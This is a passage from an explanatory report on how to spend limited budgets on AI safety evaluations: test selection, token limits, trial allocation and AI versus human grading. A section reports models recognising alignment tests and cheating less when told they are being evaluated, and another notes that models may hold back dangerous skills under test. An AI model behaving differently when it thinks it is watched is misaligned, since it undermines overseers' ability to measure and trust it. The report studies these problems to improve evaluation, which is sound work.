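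A cheaper test improves the best set only if the money saved makes room for something else. In the six-test example without overlap, the best set is B, C and D, which is worth 83 and uses the full $55,000. If the team shortens the question set A and cuts its cost from $5,000 to $1,000 without lowering its worth, the best set stays the same, because A, B, C and D together would still cost $56,000. If the team instead shortens the safeguard test B and cuts its cost from $10,000 to $5,000, all four fit the budget exactly and are worth 93.

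Both studies used single questions and answers. Spagliardi and colleagues leave agent tasks to future work, though a shorter suite would save far more money on those tasks. Shortening the suite would hardly reduce setup costs in either case.

The method also needs past results, which a new dangerous-capability test would not have. The AIR-Bench table contains about 467,000 answers, and a six-question test saves 5,688 answers per model. A team that had to collect the whole table itself would need to test 82 more models before the savings made up for that work. Spagliardi and colleagues therefore recommend the method for benchmarks that evaluators will use repeatedly, and suggest running the full benchmark for a one-off evaluation.

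### What a short test can miss

A ranking shows which of two models is safer but not whether either is safe enough. On held-out models, the fixed test for refusal strictness had a typical error of 0.047, or about five percentage points. Suppose a team requires a score of 90% and the short test predicts 93%. If the errors are normally distributed, there is about a one-in-four chance that the full score is below 90%. The team could run the full test whenever the prediction is this close to the required score.

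*Model or Scaffold?* cites a similar finding for agents. When the scaffold changes, a subset of tasks can preserve the ranking of agents even though it gets their absolute scores wrong. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) addresses the problem of inaccurate absolute scores with a method that chooses questions adaptively under a fixed budget and still gives valid confidence intervals for a model's accuracy on the full set. Even a perfect estimate of the full score would not measure risk, because a benchmark may not predict how the model behaves in use.

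Short tests are also bad at finding rare, severe failures. A question that nearly every earlier model passed has a pass probability close to 1, so it gives almost no information. With a pass probability of 0.99 and discrimination of 1, its information is 0.01. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed questions on which all the models did equally well because these can't distinguish between models, but a new model might still fail one of those questions disastrously.

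Random selection doesn't solve this. If only one of HarmBench's 400 questions would expose the failure, a random set of ten has a 2.5% chance of including it. The scores can also lose information about severity, because Spagliardi and colleagues reduced graded judgments to "safe" or "unsafe". A team can make the questions about the worst harms compulsory, as it can with whole tests. A ten-question version of HarmBench with 50 of these added would still have 85% fewer questions than the original.

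### When the developer knows the test

The knapsack method also assumes that choosing a test doesn't change its value. That assumption is weakest for short fixed tests, because a developer can train a model on 25 known questions far more easily than on several thousand. Neither study measured how much this happens with safety tests, though Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their results don't show that the same questions will stay informative for future models.

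The release decision from the EU case shows how much worth a team could lose. There, a test that was right 90% of the time was worth 6.3. Suppose tuning halves the share of dangerous models that it detects, from 90% to 45%, without making any model safer. The test is then worth

4.5% × 100 − 13.5% × 15 = 2.5.

The first term is the loss avoided, and the second is the cost of safeguards for the 13.5% of models with a positive result. Knapsack selection that still uses 6.3 as the test's value will spend more of the budget on the test than it is worth.

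If training on the test questions teaches the model to refuse harmful requests in general, its higher score reflects a real improvement. A team can check by comparing the model's scores on the known questions and on new ones of similar difficulty. A model that passes 70% of the new questions would pass all 25 known ones by luck only about once in 7,500 tries.

### Drawing tests and questions at random

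If the team draws its test at random after the developer has finished training, the developer can't tune to that test alone. Suppose the team can afford either the 90% test, worth 6.3, or one that is right 80% of the time, worth 4.1. As before, tuning halves the detection rate of whichever test the developer targets, which lowers the first test's worth to 2.5 or the second's to 0.7.

| Team's policy | No tuning | Tuned to the 90% test | Tuned to the 80% test |
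|---|---|---|---|
| Always the 90% test | 6.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Always the 80% test | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| Coin toss | 5.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 |

A developer that knows the policy will tune to the test where tuning hurts the team most. Always using the 90% test then yields 2.5, while the coin toss yields at least 3.3. If nobody tunes, the coin toss lowers the yield by 1.1, so it is worth using only where tuning is likely. A developer with enough resources could also tune to both tests, and then the coin toss wouldn't help.

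Drawing questions at random within a test is cheaper. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed about 55 random questions to match 25 adaptive ones on the average of all eight benchmarks. Thirty extra questions cost very little if a program grades them, but thirty agent tasks could cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Adaptive testing can't replace random selection, because anyone with the published difficulties and discriminations can work out which questions it tends to select. As a compromise, a team could draw at random from the few hundred most informative questions.

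Scores from different draws of questions are harder to compare. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, note that the average score on a subset mixes the model's ability with the difficulty of the questions. Item response theory can correct for this by putting models that answered different questions on one scale, but it requires knowing the difficulty of every question in the pool. Running 25 replacement questions on 134 earlier models would take 3,350 answers, and some of those models may no longer be available.

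Rotation also requires keeping the question pool private. A private pool stays useful longer, but outsiders can't check the questions or repeat the test. The developer may still see the questions when the evaluator sends them to the developer's servers, unless the developer agrees not to log them.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also react to the test itself. It can recognise the kind of situation even if it has never seen the question, so drawing questions at random doesn't help. Models now routinely recognise *alignment evaluations*, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In a test described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports the same figure.

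There is less evidence that models act on the possibility of being tested than that they consider it. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little indication of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

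A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that tempts them to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

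Tests can also make models look less safe than they do in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did, and a correct description moved the results in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. A team therefore can't correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

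In the release example, doubling the rate at which a test flags safe models, from 10% to 20%, lowers the test's worth from 6.3 to about 5.0. Halving the number of dangerous models it detects lowers its worth further, to 2.5. For dangerous-capability tests, a model's awareness that it is being tested mainly weakens negative results, because the model may hold back a skill it has but can't display one it lacks.

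More realistic tests could reduce the problem, but they would take more engineering time. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated work as research assistants at an AI laboratory. The models could tell tests from real use when asked, but not reliably in the institute's more realistic set-up. Newer models may be better at telling them apart. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) say that evaluators also shouldn't dismiss bad behaviour because the model thought the situation was simulated.

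Item response theory can flag a model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones, because that pattern of answers is improbable even if the total looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to behave with unusual caution during a test, then looked for such patterns and for changes from each model's earlier level. Together, these checks caught 94–97% of the runs. The experiment did not include models trained to behave differently under test, which may be harder to catch.

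The check on patterns also flags 10% of ordinary models. If 5% of models behave differently under test and the checks catch 95% of them, at least two-thirds of the flags will be false alarms. A flag is therefore only a reason to investigate, and the team has to budget for the investigations. The checks also need more answers than the shortest tests provide. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 40 questions to detect a change in level and 100 to 196 to detect improbable patterns, so a team that wants both checks can't cut HarmBench to ten questions.

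## The UK AI Security Institute: how much to spend on each test

Cutting questions makes a test cheaper, but the cost of an agent test depends mostly on the token limit per trial and the number of trials. Both were fixed in the knapsack examples so far. AISI's 2026 studies measured how much a test can underestimate a model's ability when the token limit is low.

### What a higher token limit reveals

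In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. Their main experiment ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They added AISI's earlier results on two hacking tests, which brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

In the main experiment, each model made ten attempts at every task. In five attempts it received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other five it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and it summarised its earlier work when the record grew too long. The table compares the upper end of each benchmark's usual budget with the new limit.

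| Benchmark | Subject | Usual tokens per trial | New limit | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software repair | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

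The token limit still matters on the two software benchmarks, despite the small gains there. AISI reports that raising it from one to ten million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%. Most of that gain comes before the top of the usual range, so a team already at the top has little to gain from raising the limit further. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual budget. The gains on FrontierMath varied widely between models, and McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 of its tasks.

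Extra tokens improved scores most consistently on hacking tests. On 71 short tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59% in two simulated attacks.

These studies count a trial as a success if any of the model's answers was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. This scoring rule suits hacking, where an attacker can see whether an exploit worked, but it overstates what a model can do for someone who can't check its answers.

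AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the evaluation company Irregular, found that success rose by about the same amount each time the token limit doubled. It suggests that a model with 5% success at two million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. Gaining another 5.4 points would take 100 million tokens per trial, twice as many as reaching 30%.

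With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per trial on average and never more than $60. Five trials on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model at the average price.

### How the limit changes the apparent pace of progress

AISI tracks models' progress in hacking with a time horizon like METR's, but for success in 80% of attempts instead of half. AISI found that this horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the leading models when the token limit was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million. The 14-hour figure may be extrapolated, since the longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI described it earlier in the year.

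Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the token limit also affects the trend. For models released over the past year, AISI estimates that the horizon doubles every 67 to 91 days at the lower limit and every 40 to 50 days at the higher one (The Decoder, *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*). At the midpoints of those ranges, 79 and 45 days, the horizon would grow about 25-fold and 275-fold in a year.

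AISI nevertheless keeps the low limit for its trend line. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without it, the newest models succeed so often that a horizon is impossible to calculate. A low, fixed limit is reasonable for comparing models over time, but a team deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know what the model can do with a large budget. METR (2026) notes that a score at one budget is enough for most purposes if scores level off early as the budget grows, but is less useful if they keep rising.

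A low token limit does the most harm on long tasks. Across 289 software and hacking tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a human needs, from thousands for a one-minute task to billions for a week's work. The relationship is loose, though. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that 6.7% of its coding tasks rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour. A team can use human time to set a rough limit, but it should expect some short tasks to exceed it.

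Leaving out the long tasks can also delay the discovery that a model has passed a danger threshold. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated evaluators who drop the hardest tasks first when money runs short. Those who used a score weighted by difficulty noticed late or never, while those who fitted a curve of success against task length noticed on time, even with much smaller budgets. But the simulated models followed that kind of curve, which gave the method an advantage it might not have with real models.

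### One long trial or several short ones

A team with a fixed number of tokens can also divide them among several trials. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long trial with ten trials a tenth as long, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the tokens raised the share of solved tasks from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro.

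On the software benchmarks and FrontierMath, splitting the tokens across several trials helped only near the top of the tested range. Ten short trials on SWE-Bench Pro overtook one long trial only when the total reached at least 23 million tokens, because each trial needs enough tokens to make progress. Newer models also gained less from splitting, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short trials. For agent tests of new models, a team should therefore make each trial long enough before adding more.

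### A knapsack with several sizes of each test

The knapsack can include these choices if each test comes in several sizes and the team buys at most one of them. A size might be a token limit, a number of trials, or a combination of both. Let size *k* of test *i* cost *cᵢₖ* and be worth *wᵢₖ*. The recurrence for the table becomes

*V*(*i*, *b*) = max{ *V*(*i* − 1, *b*), maxₖ [ *wᵢₖ* + *V*(*i* − 1, *b* − *cᵢₖ*) ] },

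where the inner maximum covers only the sizes that fit the remaining budget. The table has as many cells as before, but each one compares more options. With 30 tests in four sizes and 500 budget steps, that is about 75,000 comparisons.

In the six-test example without overlap, suppose the autonomy test D comes in three sizes:

| Size of D | Cost ($1,000s) | Worth | Added worth per added $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
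| Small | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Standard | 25 | 35 | 1.0 |
| Large | 40 | 45 | 0.67 |

With only the standard size, the best set was B, C and D, worth 83. Now the team can buy A, B, C and the small D for exactly $55,000, a set worth 88. The small D is worth 5 points less than the standard D, but it saves $5,000, which makes room for A, worth 10 points.

Greedy selection finds the same set if it treats each larger size as an upgrade. The team ranks all purchases and upgrades by added worth per added dollar, so it buys A, B, C and the small D before it considers E, F or a bigger D. *Simpler Algorithms for Knapsack, Subset Sum, and Min-Plus Convolution* (2026) explains why this works when each upgrade adds less worth per dollar than the one before it. The ranking then never puts an upgrade ahead of the size it builds on, and no other selection with the same total cost can be worth more. Greedy selection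 can fall short only if the next upgrade doesn't fit and money is left over, and here the team spends the whole budget.

The graders would have to score every size, which multiplies their work. Instead, they could score only the full-sized test, and the team could estimate scores for the smaller sizes from earlier models' results at different token limits. That would tend to overrate the smaller sizes for a new model, because new models gain more than earlier models do from the tokens that a smaller size leaves out.

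### Tests that reveal nothing below a threshold

Upgrades don't always have diminishing returns. One of AISI's simulated attacks, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A trial with 10 million tokens therefore shows almost nothing about whether a model can carry out the whole attack, since even a very capable model would fail. Partial progress is still informative, so the threshold applies only when the evaluator wants to know whether the model can finish.

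Suppose a team has $30,000 to spend on an attack test, a question set, or both. The attack test is worth nothing if the team spends $10,000 or $20,000 on it, but 45 if it spends $30,000. The first $10,000 spent on the question set adds 10, the second adds 8, and the third adds 6. A greedy method chooses whichever option gains the most from the next $10,000. Since the first $10,000 of the attack test adds nothing, the method puts the whole budget into questions, for a total value of 24 instead of 45.

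The fix is to remove any size that offers less per dollar than going straight to a larger one. This leaves the attack test with one size, which offers 45 for $30,000, or 1.5 per $1,000. The first block of questions offers 1.0 per $1,000, so greedy selection now picks the attack test.

This doesn't help if a slightly better bargain uses up part of the money first. If the first block of questions is worth 16, greedy selection picks it, leaves too little money for the attack test, and ends with a total value of 30. Comparing the greedy set with the best single purchase restores the guarantee of at least half the optimal value, and the exact table avoids the problem. In *Multiple-Choice Knapsack with Small Items* (2026), the money left over is always less than the cost of some remaining upgrade. Little money is therefore left over when upgrades are small, but a threshold makes them large, so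 more may go unspent.

A team also has to know the threshold, which may differ between models. Flat results don't establish where it is. On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues saw the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, level off at a low number of steps and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, at a high one. An evaluator who saw only repeated failures at small budgets couldn't tell whether a model lacked the skill or needed more tokens. AISI is trying to define *minimum informative budgets*, at which the difficulty of the hardest task a model can solve stops rising, and to predict the results of expensive trials from cheaper ones.

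Irregular suggests measuring *cost per success*, the price of all the trials divided by the number that succeed. If trials cost $1, $4 and $10 at three token limits, and 2%, 20% and 25% of them succeed, the cost per success is $50, $20 and $40. The middle limit is the most economical, so an attacker who watches costs would choose it. A safety team that worries about a well-funded attacker would still want to test at the highest limit, where the success rate is five percentage points higher.

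### How to divide trials between tests

After setting the token limits, the team has to decide how many trials to run on each test. Suppose one trial of test *i* costs *cᵢ* and its result has a standard deviation of *σᵢ*. With *nᵢ* independent trials, the variance of the average result is *σᵢ*²/*nᵢ*. The aim is to minimise the total

*σ*₁²/*n*₁ + *σ*₂²/*n*₂ + …

while keeping *c*₁*n*₁ + *c*₂*n*₂ + … within the budget.

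One more trial of test *i* lowers the total variance by about *σᵢ*²/*nᵢ*², which is *σᵢ*²/(*cᵢnᵢ*²) per dollar. If this figure were higher for one test than for another, moving a little money to the first would lower the total. At the minimum it must therefore be the same for every test, which means that

*nᵢ* is proportional to *σᵢ*/√*cᵢ*.

A test with twice the standard deviation gets twice as many trials. A test whose trials cost four times as much gets half as many, but still costs twice as much in total.

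Suppose two tests have standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.3, their trials cost 1 and 9, and the budget is 140. For pass-or-fail trials, these deviations correspond to success rates of 50% and 10%. The rule gives 0.5/1 = 0.5 and 0.3/3 = 0.1, a ratio of five to one. Five cheap trials and one expensive trial cost 14, so the team can afford ten such groups, or 50 and 10 trials. The total variance is

0.25/50 + 0.09/10 = 0.005 + 0.009 = 0.014.

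Running 14 trials of each also costs 140, but the variance is 0.34/14, or 0.024. Reaching 0.014 with equal numbers of trials would cost about 243.

A team doesn't need to follow the rule exactly. Running 68 cheap trials and 8 expensive ones divides the money almost equally and gives a variance of 0.015. When tests have very different prices, most of the gain comes from running more trials of the cheaper ones.

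The rule treats errors in all tests as equally bad. Giving the variance of test *i* a weight *hᵢ* makes its number of trials proportional to √*hᵢ* · *σᵢ*/√*cᵢ*, so a test with four times the weight gets twice as many trials. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar square-root rule for deciding which of several models to evaluate next.

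The standard deviations are unknown before testing, so the team would estimate them from a few pilot trials. These estimates can be badly wrong for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails all five pilot trials, the estimated deviation is zero and the rule assigns no more trials to that test. A simple safeguard is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the pilot results. The estimated success rate is then 1/7 and the deviation 0.35, so the test still gets trials.

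### Stopping when an estimate is precise enough

AISI's optstop, a free software tool, adjusts the number of trials while an evaluation is running. After each batch it calculates a *credible interval*, a range that contains the success rate with a chosen probability, 97% by default. It then applies two rules:

- *Precision*: stop when the interval is narrower than a target. A target of 0.05 puts the estimate within about 2.5 percentage points either way.
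- *Stabilisation*: stop when the interval has almost ceased to narrow, even if it is still wider than the target.

The tool applies the rules both to repeated trials on one task and to a whole group of tasks. If neither rule is satisfied, it runs every planned trial. The rules don't factor in the cost of a trial, so a team whose trials vary widely in cost would have to reflect that in its targets.

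Pilditch tested the tool on public benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing. The nine settings combined three kinds of score with low, medium and high performance, and each had about 200 tasks with ten trials per task. The tool would have saved 57% to 97% of the planned trials, and the shortened runs changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. On pass-or-fail tests it would have saved 59% to 84%, less than on tests with continuous scores, because each pass-or-fail result carries less information.

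The savings depend on how many trials were originally planned. In Pilditch's data, most of the uncertainty disappeared within the first 200 to 400 of 2,000 trials. A team that can run only 100 long agent trials has much less to cut, although AISI points out that saving even a few expensive trials can be worthwhile.

Stopping early is most dangerous when a model rarely succeeds, because a single success may be what the evaluator is looking for. So when the estimated success rate falls below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target. It also requires stronger evidence that the interval has stabilised.

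None of the nine benchmark settings triggered this safeguard, because the lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on artificial data with a true rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, the tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With it, the tool continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%.

That experiment switched the safeguard on below 10% instead of the default 1%. At the default threshold, the tool's early estimate of 2.7% would not have triggered the safeguard, so a team looking for rare successes should probably raise the threshold. The model behind optstop's pass-or-fail estimates also can't represent a success rate below about 0.25% on any task.

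### Why rare events limit the savings

Precision in percentage points is a poor target for a rare event. If an unsafe action happens with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. For large *n*, it is about

3/*n*.

If a model takes no unsafe actions in 300 trials, its true rate of unsafe actions could still be about 1%, or 10,000 in a million similar uses. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no unsafe actions, which would cost $30,000 at $10 each. The same calculation applies to a dangerous skill that the model shows only occasionally.

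Running 90% fewer trials therefore makes the upper limit ten times as high. A clean record over 2,000 trials puts the rate below 0.15%, but after 200 trials the limit is 1.5%. Both estimates look precise to within a couple of percentage points, but only the larger test rules out rates between 0.15% and 1.5%.

The evaluator learns even less from repeated trials on the same tasks. Suppose the 300 trials are ten runs of each of 30 tasks, and the model either always or never acts unsafely on a given task. The evaluator then has only 30 independent observations, and even if none of them is unsafe, nearly 10% of similar tasks could still trigger the unsafe action. When failures are rare and depend on the situation, the evaluator learns more from new tasks than from repeating old ones.

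### Sending more trials to severe failures

When a team can't run thousands of trials, it can concentrate on the situations where failure would do the most harm. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) tested this approach in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* with 70 scenarios in which an AI agent serves an airline's customers. Before running any trials, they scored each scenario's impact from 1 (looking up information) to 5 (an irreversible action).

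Their policy uses *Thompson sampling*, a method for choosing between options whose success rates are unknown. The policy keeps a probability distribution over each scenario's failure rate. Before every trial, it draws one random rate from each distribution, multiplies it by that scenario's impact score, and runs the scenario with the highest product. It then updates that scenario's distribution with the result.

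Suppose the policy starts with every failure rate equally likely. A scenario with impact 5 then has an average product of 2.5, while the product for a scenario with impact 1 can never exceed 1. If the agent passes the high-impact scenario eight times in a row, its expected failure rate falls to 10% and its average product to 0.5. If the agent has failed the low-impact scenario in all three of its trials, that scenario's average product is 0.8, so the policy will often choose it instead. But the draws are random, so the high-impact scenario still gets an occasional trial.

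The full version also learns from features of the scenarios, such as whether they involve a payment. It can then estimate the failure rate of a scenario it has not yet run, which helped most in the first 100 trials.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury evaluated the policy on 824 recorded trials. Whenever the policy chose a scenario, they gave it one of that scenario's recorded results. They repeated this 30 times with the results in different orders, and compared the policies with an oracle that had access to every result in advance. The score was the sum of the impact scores of all the failures found.

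| Way of choosing 50 trials | Share of the oracle's score |
|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 25% |
| Highest observed failure rate | 66% |
| Highest impact × observed failure rate | 82% |
| Thompson sampling with scenario features | 86% |

Weighting by impact and observed failures gives most of the improvement, and a team could do that in a spreadsheet. The advantage over equal allocation shrinks as the budget grows. With 700 trials, equal allocation reached 81%, because few recorded failures were left to find.

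The score counts every repeat of the same failure. A scenario with impact 5 that fails ten times contributes 50 points, although a developer may learn what is wrong from the first two or three failures. The 86% is therefore not a share of the agent's distinct faults. Equal allocation scored badly partly because it spread its 50 trials over 50 scenarios, but a team looking for unknown problems may want that spread.

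Failures were also common in these records. Equal allocation found about 22 failures in 50 trials, so we can learn little from the replay about dangers that appear once in a thousand trials. A replay also cannot find failures that nobody recorded. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury classed 24 scenarios as never failing, but each had only 6 to 17 trials. A scenario with no failures in 17 trials could still fail 16% of the time, and one with no failures in six trials could fail 39% of the time. All the trials came from one airline benchmark and one older model, GPT-4o, so the policy might do better or worse elsewhere.

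Concentrating on failures also inflates the observed failure rate. The reported figures imply that the policy's 50 trials contained about 44 failures, twice as many as under equal allocation. Someone who took those trials as representative would conclude that the agent fails 87% of the time, when the true figure is closer to 42%.

A team with 200 trials could avoid much of this by running each of the 70 scenarios once and letting the policy assign the other 130. The 70 planned trials would give an undistorted estimate of the failure rate. Even so, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn against treating a scenario as safe just because the policy stopped choosing it.

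## Cheap AI graders and expensive human graders

The choice of grader affects both a test's cost and how far the team can trust the result. An expert who takes ten minutes to read a transcript costs $25 at the $150 an hour assumed earlier, while an AI model may grade it for cents. But AI graders can miss many harmful answers. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, two models built to detect harmful content, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items respectively. If a grader misses half of the harmful answers, a model that gives them 10% of the time will seem to give them 5% of the time.

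A team can also combine the two kinds of grader. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) worked out how to divide a fixed budget between a cheap, less accurate grader and an expensive, more accurate one. The aim is to estimate the average score the expensive grader would give if it scored everything.

### Correcting cheap scores with a few expensive ones

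In the simplest version, the cheap grader scores every answer and the expensive grader also scores a random share *p* of them. The average gap between the two scores on the shared answers estimates the cheap grader's bias. Suppose the cheap grader passes 80% of all answers, and on the shared answers its pass rate is 10 percentage points higher than the expensive grader's. The corrected estimate of the pass rate is then 70%.

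Let *G* be the cheap score of an answer and *H* the expensive one, and let *x* be 1 if the team buys the expensive score and 0 if it doesn't. Each answer contributes

*D* = *G* + (*H* − *G*) · *x*/*p*,

and the estimate is the average of these contributions. Since *x* is 1 with probability *p*, *x*/*p* averages 1, so *D* has the same average as *H*. The estimate is therefore right on average, however biased the cheap grader is.

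The correction adds noise, because it rests on only some of the answers. The formula can also be written as

*D* = *H* + (*H* − *G*)(*x*/*p* − 1).

The last bracket averages zero, has a variance of 1/*p* − 1, and doesn't depend on the scores. If *V* is the variance of the expensive score and *M* is the mean squared gap between the two scores, the variance of *D* is

*V* + *M*(1/*p* − 1) = *V* − *M* + *M*/*p*.

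For pass-or-fail scores, *M* is simply the share of answers on which the two graders disagree.

### The best share of expensive scores

Let a cheap score cost *c* and an expensive one *C*. Each answer then costs *c* + *pC* on average, so a budget of *B* covers *B*/(*c* + *pC*) answers. The variance of the estimate is

(*c* + *pC*)(*V* − *M* + *M*/*p*) / *B*.

After multiplying out the brackets, only two terms depend on *p*: *pC*(*V* − *M*), which rises with *p*, and *cM*/*p*, which falls. Their product is the same for every *p*, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives

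*p* = √( (*c*/*C*) · *M*/(*V* − *M*) ).

The formula applies when the expensive score costs more than the cheap one and *M* is less than *V* · *C*/(*C* + *c*). If *M* is larger, the cheap scores are too inaccurate to help, and the expensive grader should score everything. The derivation also assumes that the answers are independent and that the team can get, for free, as many as it can afford to grade.

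Suppose a cheap score costs 0.01, an expensive one costs 1, *V* is 0.25 and *M* is 0.05. In a pass-or-fail test, these values of *V* and *M* mean the model passes half the time and the graders disagree on one answer in twenty. The best share is √(0.01 × 0.05/0.20) = 5%.

With a budget of 100, the expensive grader alone could score 100 answers, with a variance of 0.25/100 = 0.0025. Under the mixed plan, each answer costs 0.06, so the team can grade about 1,667 answers and buy expensive scores for 83 of them. The variance is

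0.06 × (0.20 + 0.05/0.05) / 100 = 0.00072,

or about 29% of the variance from expensive grading alone. The standard error falls from 5 percentage points to 2.7.

The team needs only a rough idea of *M* and *V*, because doubling or halving the share raises the variance by 7%. A poor guess makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

The mixed plan needs only 24 expensive scores, along with 480 cheap ones, to match 100 expensive scores. A saving this large requires a good cheap grader. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction method can cut the number of expensive scores by more than half if the AI grader is no more capable than the model it grades. This may often be the case for teams that test the newest models.

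### Sending doubtful answers to the expert

Random checking works badly when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of answers are dangerous, and the AI grader flags 95% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. The graders still disagree on 5% of answers, but *V* is now only 0.0099, so *M* is larger than *V* and the AI grader's raw scores are useless. The team can improve them by giving each flagged answer a score of 0.16, the chance that it is dangerous, and each unflagged answer a score close to zero. Even then, at the same prices as before, the best random mix has 93% of the variance of expert grading alone.

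Angelopoulos and colleagues' *active* policy instead sets each answer's chance of getting an expensive score in proportion to the typical size of the cheap grader's error on answers of that kind, up to a maximum of 1. In this example, the expert would read 97% of the flagged answers and 6% of the others. To keep the estimate unbiased, the team divides each correction by the chance that the expert would read that answer. The variance falls to 22% of the variance from expert grading alone.

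This policy is not a reliable way to discover dangers that the AI grader can't detect. Among 10,000 answers, the AI grader would miss about five of the 100 dangerous ones, and there is a 73% chance that the expert would read none of those five. When the expert does read one, that answer counts as about 16 dangerous answers, so the estimate rises sharply.

### What the method saved on real data

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both policies on existing datasets, none of them about safety. On the main dataset, they estimated how often GPT-4 answered people's questions better than Claude 2.1 did. The expensive score was the majority of ten ratings by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap score came from a small model they had trained to predict those ratings. For a typical error of 0.05, the active policy needed about 40% of the budget that expensive scores alone would have required. On a version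 of the dataset with only the easiest and hardest comparisons, it needed about 50%.

These savings came from replacing one AI grader with a cheaper one. Results were mixed on other datasets, which had human scores. For answers that had to be both correct and supported by a cited document, the active policy did hardly better than random checking. The cheap grader's stated confidence poorly predicted where it was wrong, and a policy given its true errors would often have done much better. For summaries in several languages, the cheap grader was so inaccurate that even the best settings gave only small gains.

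All the scores already existed, so the experimenters only had to decide which ones to use. A team with a new test doesn't know *M* or *V* in advance. One solution in the experiments was to buy expensive scores for the first 200 answers, but that would cost $5,000 at $25 each. A team that needs a standard error of only 5 percentage points would do better to guess the share, because 100 expert scores alone would be precise enough.

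The other solution was to take the settings from earlier models. This is safe as long as the team still buys some expensive scores for the new model. Reusing the correction itself is riskier, as Landesberg and Narayan (2025) found in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They used expensive scores for 5% of answers to learn how to convert cheap scores into expensive ones, and then ranked five versions of a chatbot. They ranked pairs of versions correctly 99% of the time, at a fourteenth of the cost of full grading. But for a version designed to be unhelpful, the conversion was off by 0.31, which they detected only by checking a small sample of that version's answers. Here too, the expensive grader was an AI model, GPT-5.

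### AI graders that make the same mistakes

Several studies have found that combining AI graders from different developers, instead of paying experts, does not work well because the graders' errors overlap too much to cancel out.

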